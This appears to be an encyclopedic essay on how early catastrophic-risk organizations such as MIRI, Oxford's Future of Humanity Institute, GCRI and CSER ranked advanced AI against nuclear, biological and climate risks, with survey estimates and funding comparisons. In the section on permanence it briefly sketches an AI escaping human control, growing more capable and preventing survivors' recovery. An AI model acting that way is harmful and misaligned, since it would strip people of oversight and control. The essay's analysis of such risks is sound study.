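# Whether to put AI first: how early catastrophic-risk organizations ranked AI against nuclear, biological and climate risks before 2014

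## The organizations and the choice they faced

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously harm human civilization worldwide. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and large asteroid impacts. Some writers add artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human ability and escapes human control. Between 2000 and 2013, several small organizations formed to study or prevent disasters on this scale. The Singularity Institute worked only on AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Lifeboat Foundation worked on many risks. The Skoll Global Threats Fund focused on five threats, which did not include AI.

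The organizations were divided over whether a group concerned with all catastrophic risks should spend its next dollar on AI before spending more on nuclear weapons, disease or the climate. People at the Singularity Institute and some of their allies thought it should. Whether their reasons were good is a separate question from how the broader organizations responded. A group may have accepted the argument, heard it without accepting it, or left no record of having heard it.

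### Terms

Writers in the field never agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe, or on whether the harm must be permanent. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short survey by an American grantmaker, applied the term to events that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. The survey drew mainly on conversations with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Baum said that some definitions include the Second World War, which did enormous damage without much altering humanity's very long-term development. Shulman said that some people stretched the term to financial crises.

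Existential risk has a stricter meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024) still treat this definition as the standard one in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. It covers extinction and also any collapse from which the survivors never recover, however many of them there are. Baum noted that some people reserve the term for extinction. The choice of definition affects how dangers are ranked. A nuclear war that killed a billion people, followed by recovery two centuries later, would be a global catastrophe by most definitions but not an existential one. A group that thinks in terms of existential risk will therefore care a great deal about whether humanity could recover from each kind of disaster.

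Human-level AI means a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Many sources of the period call it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked researchers when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed its designers could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and machine ability might soon far exceed human ability. The Singularity Institute made this its central concern and, according to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting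 from such an explosion. Scientists of the period were often more skeptical about the explosion than about human-level AI. A person could expect human-level AI within a few decades and still doubt that it would improve itself very quickly.

### The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*. (Beard and Torres give 2005, but the timeline traces the institute's stated purpose back to 2000.) Until 2006, the institute wrote on its tax forms that this purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was its term for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. The wording changed in 2007, and over these years the institute's emphasis moved from building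 a friendly AI to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one. The institute started with AI as something worth building, rather than picking it from a list of dangers, and compared it with other dangers later.

In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University the month before, and the two organizations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. MIRI (2013) said its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". With the conference sold and a separate organization running its training in rational thinking, MIRI now did only research.

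The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University began with a broad agenda rather than a focus on AI. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School. On an early web page, the institute said it would study "big picture issues for humanity", without singling out any technology. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that for the first few years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and that much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to improve human abilities. AI was one of several topics at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke.

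The balance shifted soon afterwards. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI as a primary research topic to a conference in January 2011, and the institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It went on studying other risks until Oxford closed it in April 2024. Its history is a useful comparison because it gave AI more and more of its time while keeping its broad remit. Sandberg attributes this largely to the subject, which proved "much deeper and wider than initially expected".

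### Four organizations with wider briefs

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank, in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. GCRI describes its subject by the size of the harm, as any event that could badly damage or destroy civilization worldwide, and does not list specific dangers.

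Three people founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER): the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype. Their first public statement, quoted in KurzweilAI's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* in June 2012, named four sources of danger: AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. The centre was still a proposal when the university publicized the plan that November, and *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that its first resident researchers had yet to arrive in the spring of 2015.

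The Skoll Global Threats Fund was a grantmaker that Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, announced in April 2009 as the Skoll Urgent Threats Fund. Its president was the physician Larry Brilliant. NonProfit PRO's *Dr. Larry Brilliant Joins Jeff Skoll to Combat Global Challenges* (2009) lists the fund's subjects as climate change, water scarcity, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East. The fund had the same five subjects in January 2010, when it announced its first grants and its new name.

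The Lifeboat Foundation is the oldest of the four. Eric Klien set it up in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and it grew as a volunteer network. Its *Advisory Board* page now lists more than 3,000 scientists, futurists and public figures on its boards. In March 2006, the blog post *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006) quoted a statement of purpose that named genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as the technologies to make safe. By August the foundation's plans were much broader. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reported proposals for defenses against asteroids and antimatter.

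### "All-hazards" and "AI-first"

Here, an organization has an all-hazards mandate if it commits to working on many kinds of catastrophe. The phrase comes from emergency management, where planners prepare for needs that many disasters share, such as shelter and communications, before they write plans for particular ones. It is a later label for these groups. In 2014, Open Philanthropy referred instead to groups that aimed to address global catastrophic risks "as a whole".

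Even at the time, informed people differed on which organizations to count. Shulman's list of organizations that identified themselves with existential risk included MIRI but omitted Lifeboat and the Skoll fund. Baum's list of organizations working on questions that cut across the dangers included Lifeboat and the Skoll fund but omitted MIRI. Each list fits its own criterion, since MIRI was clearly worried about human extinction but clearly had no program on nuclear war or disease.

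The Skoll fund was only loosely a catastrophic-risk organization. Its founder had settled on a short list of five subjects by the day of the launch, and two of them, water scarcity and conflict in the Middle East, would not have appeared on most lists of threats to civilization. An organization that defines its field by the size of the harm, as GCRI does, has to check from time to time whether it has missed a danger, but a fund with five named subjects can do good work for years without checking.

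AI-first priority is the view that the next unit of money or effort should go to risks from advanced AI before other catastrophic risks. The view is about where extra effort does the most good, not which disaster is most likely. Someone could believe that nuclear war is the more probable catastrophe of the coming decade and still put AI first, on the grounds that thousands of people already work on nuclear war or that humanity could recover from it. An organization can also put AI first and still work on other risks. After 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute came close to giving AI first place while keeping a mandate to study everything else.

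Priorities mattered to most of these groups because they had little money and few staff. Open Philanthropy estimated that, apart from the Skoll fund, they shared a few million dollars a year, and a research staff could be three people. A researcher who spent a year on pandemics could not spend it on AI, unless the work helped with both. The shortage also led institutions to share staff. The *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* explained that when CSER needed someone to run it in 2013, it bought part of the working time of a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute. Tallinn's seed money paid for this.

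Organizations did not always work on their stated priorities, though. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford institute took on less relevant research "just to pay the bills", because academic grants were tied to particular subjects. The Skoll fund, by contrast, had one wealthy donor and far more money than the others, so a lack of money cannot explain why it left out AI.

After what it called a "rather cursory" investigation, Open Philanthropy had no strong view on whether work on particular risks or work across them was likely to do more good.

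### AI around 2010

Human-level AI seemed remote to most scientists of the time, and the software in use supported that view. It was narrow AI, with each program built for one kind of task. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, listed trading systems, video games, combat robots and fraud detection as examples, and the University of Cambridge's 2012 article added face recognition. AI researchers had aimed from the start to build a machine with general abilities, but Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel noted in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, an academic article on the same survey of specialists, that this goal occupied only a fraction of the field's efforts.

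Expectations were modest even among people especially interested in the subject. In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at its conference on machine intelligence how likely IBM's Watson program was to win its coming match on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which it won the next month. The median answer was 64.5%, according to an April 2011 blog post by Anders Sandberg.

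In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers, whose findings were the closest thing to an official view. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later summarized the mood in his slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, writing that the field's progress called for careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, seemed too alarmist.

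Answers to polls on timing were less dismissive. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 answers collected at that same 2011 conference, a response rate of about 41%. The median participant gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. In Müller and Bostrom's larger poll of four groups, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, though only 31% of those approached replied. People who expect nothing to happen have little reason to fill in such a questionnaire, and Sandberg warned that the 2011 sample was small and self-selected. The polls are therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, though they are decent evidence of what interested people believed.

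Two people who accepted the same AI forecast of 2040 or 2050 could still rank the dangers in opposite orders, depending on how far ahead they were planning. For a researcher concerned with humanity's prospects over centuries, thirty or forty years was soon, and the problem might take that long to solve. The Skoll fund drew up its first budget for three to five years, and over that period it could reasonably put pandemics and nuclear weapons ahead of a danger expected around 2050.

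Selman observed that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. All four broader organizations had set their scope before that shift. Price told Hebden that in 2011 it was still startling to meet someone as established in the computer industry as Tallinn who took the risk from AI seriously.

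## Whether an AI catastrophe would be uniquely permanent

People who agreed about when human-level AI might arrive could still disagree about how much to worry about it. The permanence argument for putting AI first is that people would probably recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic, but probably not from losing control of a very capable AI.

Carl Shulman made this argument to two analysts from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, in September 2013. According to GiveWell's summary, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), he said that AI seemed to pose a larger existential risk than other catastrophes, because even after a nuclear war the chance of extinction or permanent collapse looked low. A dangerous AI would become more capable over time, he explained, while the effects of a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, would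 become less deadly and let people recover.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Losing humanity's whole future would be far worse than losing most of the people now alive.
2. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild.
3. A hostile or indifferent AI would grow more capable with time, so recovery would not come.
4. AI therefore makes up a larger share of existential risk than of catastrophic risk.

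The conclusion is about shares, so it could be true even if AI were a small danger overall. To justify putting AI first, one also needs to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### How much the future counts

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. But he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

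Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quoted this passage and estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, 10¹⁶ more people could live. About seven billion people were alive in 2013, so a war that killed 99% of them would end nearly seven billion lives. Killing the last 1% as well would prevent more than a million times as many future lives. The estimate excludes settlements in space and minds that run on computers, either of which would make it much larger. Even without them, he calculated, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

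Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) divided global risks into endurable ones, from which humanity could recover, and terminal ones, which he called existential. He counted a world war with conventional weapons and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. A donor who follows this rule will compare dangers mainly by their chance of being terminal. In 2013 Bostrom warned that if more research money became available, much of it might go to global catastrophes that carried "little or no existential risk", a concern that applies directly to groups with an all-hazards mandate.

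Some people deny that anyone loses anything by never being born. Shulman mentioned this view to GiveWell, and Bostrom cited the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon. For someone who counts only people now alive, the difference between Parfit's two wars is about 70 million deaths, a hundredth of the difference between peace and the war with survivors. Bostrom replied that other moral views also condemn extinction. For example, the philosopher Robert Adams wrote that people owe loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. That is a good reason to care about extinction, but it does not make extinction a million times worse than a war with survivors. Bostrom accepted that the priority of existential risk could vary substantially between moral theories.

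One can also accept Parfit's values and doubt that the future will be long. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that humanity goes extinct. If that risk never changes, the expected time to extinction is 1/0.001, or 1,000 years. If the population stays at seven billion and each person lives a century, 70 billion people will live in that time, so the future is worth about ten times the present population rather than a million times.

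Shulman thought the annual risk would fall because technology would bring fewer surprises as it approached its limits, violence had been declining over history, and a single accident could hardly destroy settlements scattered across space. He expected a civilization descended from ours to exist in a million years. Nobody can check that forecast, but believing it raises the value of the future in this argument from ten times the present population to a million times or more.

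Few donors reasoned this way at the time. Shulman told GiveWell that philanthropists in the area seemed more concerned with catastrophic risks than existential ones. No major philanthropist funding the area appeared to give heavy weight to future generations.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

Bostrom was less confident about recovery in 2002 than he later became. His paper that year ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of likelihood. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, in which someone releases microscopic robots that copy themselves and consume living things. Nuclear war was second, and third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. A badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, was fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus. Runaway global warming was last.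 Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion. But he had just defined existential risk, and he ranked nuclear war above AI even as a cause of extinction, where AI should rank higher than it does on other measures.

He worried that people reduced to stone-age conditions by a nuclear war might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal species. He also worried that, if they survived, they might find that their ancestors had already used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. But he added that surviving records of modern technology would help them.

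By 2013 Bostrom had come to argue that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail, since one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war and a complete collapse. He suggested some possible explanations, such as the permanent loss of a critical resource or an irreversible discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization, but he did not estimate how likely they were.

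Bostrom pointed out that the world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic barely show on a graph of world population. But none of them destroyed industry everywhere at once, so they are better evidence about recovery from disasters of similar size than about recovery from the loss of civilization.

For climate change, Shulman relied on the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he said had found that warming extreme enough to kill everyone directly, by making the Earth like Venus, was very improbable. Less severe warming might still combine with other problems and cause a collapse. The economist Martin Weitzman thought the probability of severe climate damage should be higher than models suggested, because the models might be wrong.

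Bostrom made the same point about risk estimates in general, and it applies to recovery as well. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a permanent collapse at 1 in 1 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the real chance of collapse given such a mistake is 1 in 100, the possible mistake adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. These numbers are invented, but they show why nobody should treat recovery as certain.

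The permanence argument can hold even if there is a fair amount of doubt about whether civilization would recover from a nuclear war. If a nuclear war that kills a billion people were twice as likely as an AI catastrophe of that size, and the AI catastrophe were always permanent, civilization would have to fail to recover from the war half the time for the two existential risks to be equal. That is much more pessimistic than Shulman's view, and Bostrom went no further in his 2002 paper than calling recovery "not completely certain". The argument depends more on how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the nuclear war were ten times as likely, a 10% chance of failing to recover would make the two risks equal.

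### A danger that grows

Most disasters weaken over time. Soot settles out of the air, radioactive material decays, and an epidemic runs short of people to infect. An AI pursuing its own goals could instead improve its software, make copies of itself and acquire more resources. It would also have a reason to stop survivors from recovering if their recovery threatened those goals.

An AI could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The scenario depends heavily on his assumption that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to do this. The scientific panel that reported in 2009 was skeptical of both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control.

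Weaker AI systems could also do great harm. If automated weapons malfunctioned and started a war, millions of people might die, but the weapons would not keep getting smarter, and the survivors could rebuild as they would after any other war. The permanence argument therefore applies only to catastrophes in which an AI system escapes control and is capable enough to stay out of control. If "AI catastrophe" means only this kind of event, then it is permanent largely by definition.

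Other dangers besides AI could also last or grow. Self-replicating robots would multiply on their own. A world government with good enough surveillance might make itself impossible to overthrow, a possibility Bostrom discussed in both papers. In 2013 he named the areas he feared researchers would neglect in favor of easier subjects. The list included superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism and future advances in synthetic biology, but not nuclear war or climate change. Permanence is a good reason to separate AI from nuclear war, natural pandemics and most climate change, but a much weaker reason to separate it from nanotechnology or a stable tyranny, so an AI catastrophe would not be uniquely permanent.

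AI also raises a question about values that an asteroid does not, because the worth of a future in which AI replaced people would depend on what the machines were like. Bostrom defined humanity broadly, as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would arguably include such an AI. But he also imagined a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, with nobody left to enjoy the wealth, and counted it as an existential catastrophe. Someone who expected the machines to live good lives might judge the loss to be smaller.

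### The 2008 conference survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) contains the figures that best illustrate the argument. Participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in Oxford in July 2008 gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most dangers, the questionnaire covered three levels of harm: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. Separate estimates for extinction were unusual. Shulman later pointed out that people who estimated the risk of a catastrophe often did not estimate the chance that it would lead to extinction.

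Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts on various catastrophic risks, and warned that they might not represent experts more widely. The conference drew on many fields, and the abstracts of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) include a talk on insurance and another on ecological diversity. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, but Aird (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, found in the appendix to a later review of such estimates that 13 people had.

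The questionnaire covered eight dangers. These were the median answers for AI, nuclear war and the two kinds of pandemic, with the extinction figure divided by the billion-dead figure in the last column:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.2 |
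| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.01 |

The ranking changes with the level of harm. For a million deaths, natural pandemics are the most likely cause and AI is the least likely. For a billion deaths, engineered pandemics and nuclear war tie for first. For extinction, AI ranks first and natural pandemics rank last, at a hundred times less likely than AI. If each column is added up, AI makes up about 8% of the total for a million deaths, 17% for a billion and 62% for extinction. Adding medians is crude, but it gives an idea of what Shulman meant.

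It also explains how the same person could give different answers to different audiences. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, an interview about the conference, Bostrom named nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemic disease among the high-ranking threats for the near to middle term. That answer is consistent with ranking AI high among threats to humanity's survival over a century.

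AI stands out less in the rest of the questionnaire. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology tied with AI at 5% for extinction, and wars of all kinds were at 4%. Adding the nanotechnology weapons to the four dangers in the table lowers AI's share of the summed extinction estimates from 62% to 38%. The survey can't be used to compare AI with climate change, which was not among its eight dangers, although several respondents suggested adding climate disasters.

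The last column of the table is based on group medians, so it can't be read as the chance that a catastrophe that kills a billion people goes on to kill everyone. The person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. That reading would be correct for a single person's answers: anyone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people and a 1% chance of killing everyone must believe that one in ten wars that kill a billion people would end in extinction.

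Three imaginary respondents show how misleading a ratio of medians can be. Ann gives AI a 1% chance of killing a billion people and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Ben answers 5% to both questions, and Cal answers 50% and 5%. The median is 5% on both questions, so the ratio is 1, which would imply that extinction is certain once a billion people have died. Yet Ann and Cal both think that only one such catastrophe in ten would cause extinction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), the review whose appendix Aird consulted, notes that combining a group's median answers to separate questions can give a substantially different result from the group's median answer to the combined question.

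The wording of the questions also makes comparison harder. Respondents estimated the total number killed up to 2100 for AI and nuclear war, but only the number killed in the single biggest pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and acknowledged that some might have meant zero, in which case the true medians were lower. With 13 answers, the median is the seventh in order, so a few different respondents could have moved it a long way.

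Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, suggested treating such estimates only as a general guide to risks that may differ by orders of magnitude, that is, by factors of ten or more. By that standard, the hundredfold gap between the extinction estimates for AI and natural pandemics is meaningful. The estimate for AI is five times that for nuclear war and two and a half times that for engineered pandemics, and neither difference is large enough to settle which risk should come first.

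The figures help answer a question left over from Parfit, which is whether the case for putting AI first depends on an enormous future. Suppose that disasters in the billion-dead column that stop short of extinction kill three billion people on average, and that extinction kills seven billion. The expected number of deaths is then about 350 million from AI, 340 million from nuclear war and 380 million from engineered pandemics. Someone who cares only about people now alive would have no reason to prioritize one over another. If extinction also means losing the 70 billion future lives implied by the Stern Review, the expected loss is nearly four billion lives from AI, less than two billion from engineered pandemics and about one billion from nuclear war. AI therefore ranks first even without a billion-year future, but only if one trusts the 5% estimate for extinction from AI.

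### Who makes the estimates

Shulman cautioned that published estimates probably run high, because people who believe existential risks are large are more likely to write about them. A questionnaire about extinction given at a conference on global catastrophes likely has the same bias.

This kind of selection would not change the order of a ranking if it inflated every danger equally, but there was less evidence to check AI estimates against. If an astronomer exaggerates the danger from asteroids, others can check the estimate against the record of past impacts. Beard and colleagues found that every source they reviewed on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, while researchers had used historical data or models for pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. They also noted that people who answer surveys at conferences may influence one another. According to Open Philanthropy,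 Baum told GiveWell in 2013 that he knew of no credible estimate even of the total risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade or two.

Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a review of James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI, said the idea that AI outranked climate change, nuclear weapons and biotechnology was confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". The reviewer belonged to that circle, and disclosed being an unpaid adviser to MIRI and having research cited in the book. People in such a small group who give similar estimates may have learned them from each other, so their agreement may count for less than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

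Selection can also work in the other direction. AI researchers who doubted the danger had chosen careers building AI, which few people would do if they expected the technology to be catastrophic, so they were not a neutral group either.

The 2008 figures nevertheless spread widely. Aird guessed in 2020 that most readers of his post had come across an extinction risk estimate from this one survey, and he believed it had contributed to his own career change. He thought people kept citing it because they had so little else to rely on.

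### Posner's case for research only

In his 2004 book, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner surveyed threats to civilization and argued that governments did too little about improbable disasters. He discussed the evidence for catastrophic risks without committing to probabilities. According to Shulman's summary for GiveWell, Posner thought the danger from AI was potentially severe but distant, so he supported more research but no other action until the situation was clearer or the technology was closer.

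A blogger who signs himself Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review of Posner's book, praised it as a thorough and fairly unbiased summary of the threats to civilization but was disappointed that it gave AI so little attention.

Posner's conclusion is compatible with the permanence argument, which does not address when a catastrophe might happen. But permanence makes waiting more dangerous. After a pandemic, governments can study their mistakes and prepare better for the next one. Bostrom observed in 2013 that this approach fails when there is no chance to learn from failure. Posner's advice works only if clear warning signs appear early enough for people to act on them.

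Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to head off speculative threats could backfire and might even raise existential risk overall. For instance, they could give governments an excuse for aggression or oppressive security measures. Research carries less of this danger than regulation or a ban, which supports Posner's position.

In practice, Posner and the people who put AI first disagreed less than it seems. MIRI itself did only research in 2013. A broader organization could have followed Posner's advice by paying one or two people to study AI and spending the rest of its money on nuclear weapons and disease. Whether one or two people would be enough depended on how long the research would take and how many others were already doing it.

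## Whether AI was the remedy, the neglected cause or the one needing an early start

Someone who doubted the permanence argument could still put AI first for three other reasons. One was that a safe and very capable AI might reduce the other dangers (the remedy argument). Another was that extra money might do the most good in AI safety because very few people worked on it (the neglect argument). The third was that safety research might take so long that it had to start decades before anyone needed the results. People objected to all three arguments at the time, including some who agreed that AI could be extremely dangerous.

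### A safe AI as the remedy

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. It could help people reduce or eliminate other existential risks. His main example was the use of advanced nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, in war or terrorism. He thought that people would probably build superintelligence sooner or later if it was possible, so they would have to face its risks anyway, but they might be able to influence whether it arrived before nanotechnology. If it did, it could protect them from nanotechnology, whereas in the reverse order they would have to survive nanotechnology without its help and then still face the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great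 care, as soon as possible".

An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in disaster whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 10% chance, which a friendly superintelligence would cut to 1%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. Developing superintelligence first therefore raises the chance of survival by about seven percentage points, even though the risk from superintelligence is 20% in either order.

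The example assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous however quickly people build it. If haste raised the 20% risk to more than about 27%, the advantage of building it first would disappear. Bostrom asked for both care and speed but did not say how much of one to give up for the other.

Yudkowsky (2008) took the argument further in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that the right order for AI and nanotechnology depended on whether either one would help people deal with the other, and had little to do with which was more dangerous. Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology and nearly any other problem, but nanotechnology would not help anyone make an AI friendly. Nanotechnology would also probably produce enormously powerful computers, and the more computing power programmers have, the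 less they need to understand about intelligence to build an AI. Even if governments handled nanotechnology perfectly, someone might later build an unfriendly AI on those computers.

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to prefer speeding up a protective technology to slowing down a dangerous one. A single well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of most of the people involved, and stopping it takes nearly everyone. In the Singularity Institute's 2010 summary of its case, Yudkowsky and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI itself. They wrote that an AI smarter than people could help eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks, and that the prospect of such benefits would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.

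AI was one of several possible remedies. The Lifeboat Foundation hoped for many kinds of protective technology, and people with enhanced intelligence might also solve problems that no one can solve now, including how to make an AI friendly. Yudkowsky had considered working on human enhancement at the start of his career, but chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time to matter. He was not confident that friendly AI was easier or safer, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found a better approach.

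The argument about order works best for technologies that do not exist yet. Nuclear weapons already existed, so nobody could arrange for AI to come before them. If a catastrophic nuclear war has a 1 in 200 chance of starting each year, and friendly AI is forty years away, there is an 18% chance of war before the remedy arrives. Even someone who fully accepted the remedy argument would have good reason to work on reducing nuclear risk in the meantime.

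The approach of very capable AI could make those forty years more dangerous. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could develop weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, and that country would be unlikely to see this as a remedy. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) raised the possibility that nuclear deterrence could become less stable if a country anticipated a rival's advances in military AI. Dario Amodei, then one of GiveWell's scientific advisers, suggested that such military uses might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

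For a donor choosing where to give next, the remedy argument raises the value of AI safety only slightly. In the example above, raising the chance of a good outcome from superintelligence by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to humanity's chance of survival if the remedy works and 0.90 points if it doesn't, a difference of a tenth. The argument lowers the value of other work much more. A program that halved the risk from nanotechnology would add four points to the chance of survival without the remedy, but only 0.4 points with it, because the risk left to halve would be only 1%. The argument mainly weakens the case for preparing for dangers that will arrive after AI, because a friendly AI would deal with most of them.

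It also requires an AI powerful enough to solve problems that governments can't. Most of the scientists on the 2008 panel seem to have doubted that AI would ever have such power. Anyone with that doubt would have to discount AI as a remedy as well as a danger.

### Money where few people work

The neglect argument rests on an assumption of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem can take the most useful tasks, and those who come later have to make do with what is left. Suppose that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. A dollar then does half as much good in a field that already has twice as much money:

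**value of one more dollar = risk × tractability ÷ money already spent**

Risk here means the expected harm at the current level of spending. Tractability is the percentage of that harm removed when spending rises by 1%. If tractability is 0.01, spending 1% more on a field removes 0.01% of its risk.

Very little money went to AI safety in this period. According to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year. Their combined $2.2 million overstates what they spent on AI, since the Oxford institute's staff of about twelve also worked on other subjects. By comparison, GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) put foundation spending on nuclear security in the tens of millions of dollars a year. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons)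 in 2012.

The table compares AI safety with these fields, assuming all are equally tractable. It uses $30 million as a plausible reading of "tens of millions", and adds a hypothetical $2.2 billion, which is what governments would spend on nuclear risk if they spent a thousand times the two institutes' total. The third column treats the risks as equal. The fourth uses the 2008 Oxford conference's median extinction estimates (5% for AI, 2% for engineered pandemics, 1% for nuclear war).

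| Field | Money already spent per year | Value of a dollar for AI safety compared with this field, if the risks are equal | The same, using the 2008 extinction estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, foundations only | $30 million | 14 times | 68 times |
| Nuclear security, with governments | $2.2 billion (invented) | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |
| Biosecurity, US government | $5 billion | 2,300 times | 5,700 times |

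AI safety's advantage comes mostly from differences in funding rather than the risk estimates. Using the figures in the second row, someone who thought nuclear war ten times as threatening as AI would still prefer AI safety by a factor of 100.

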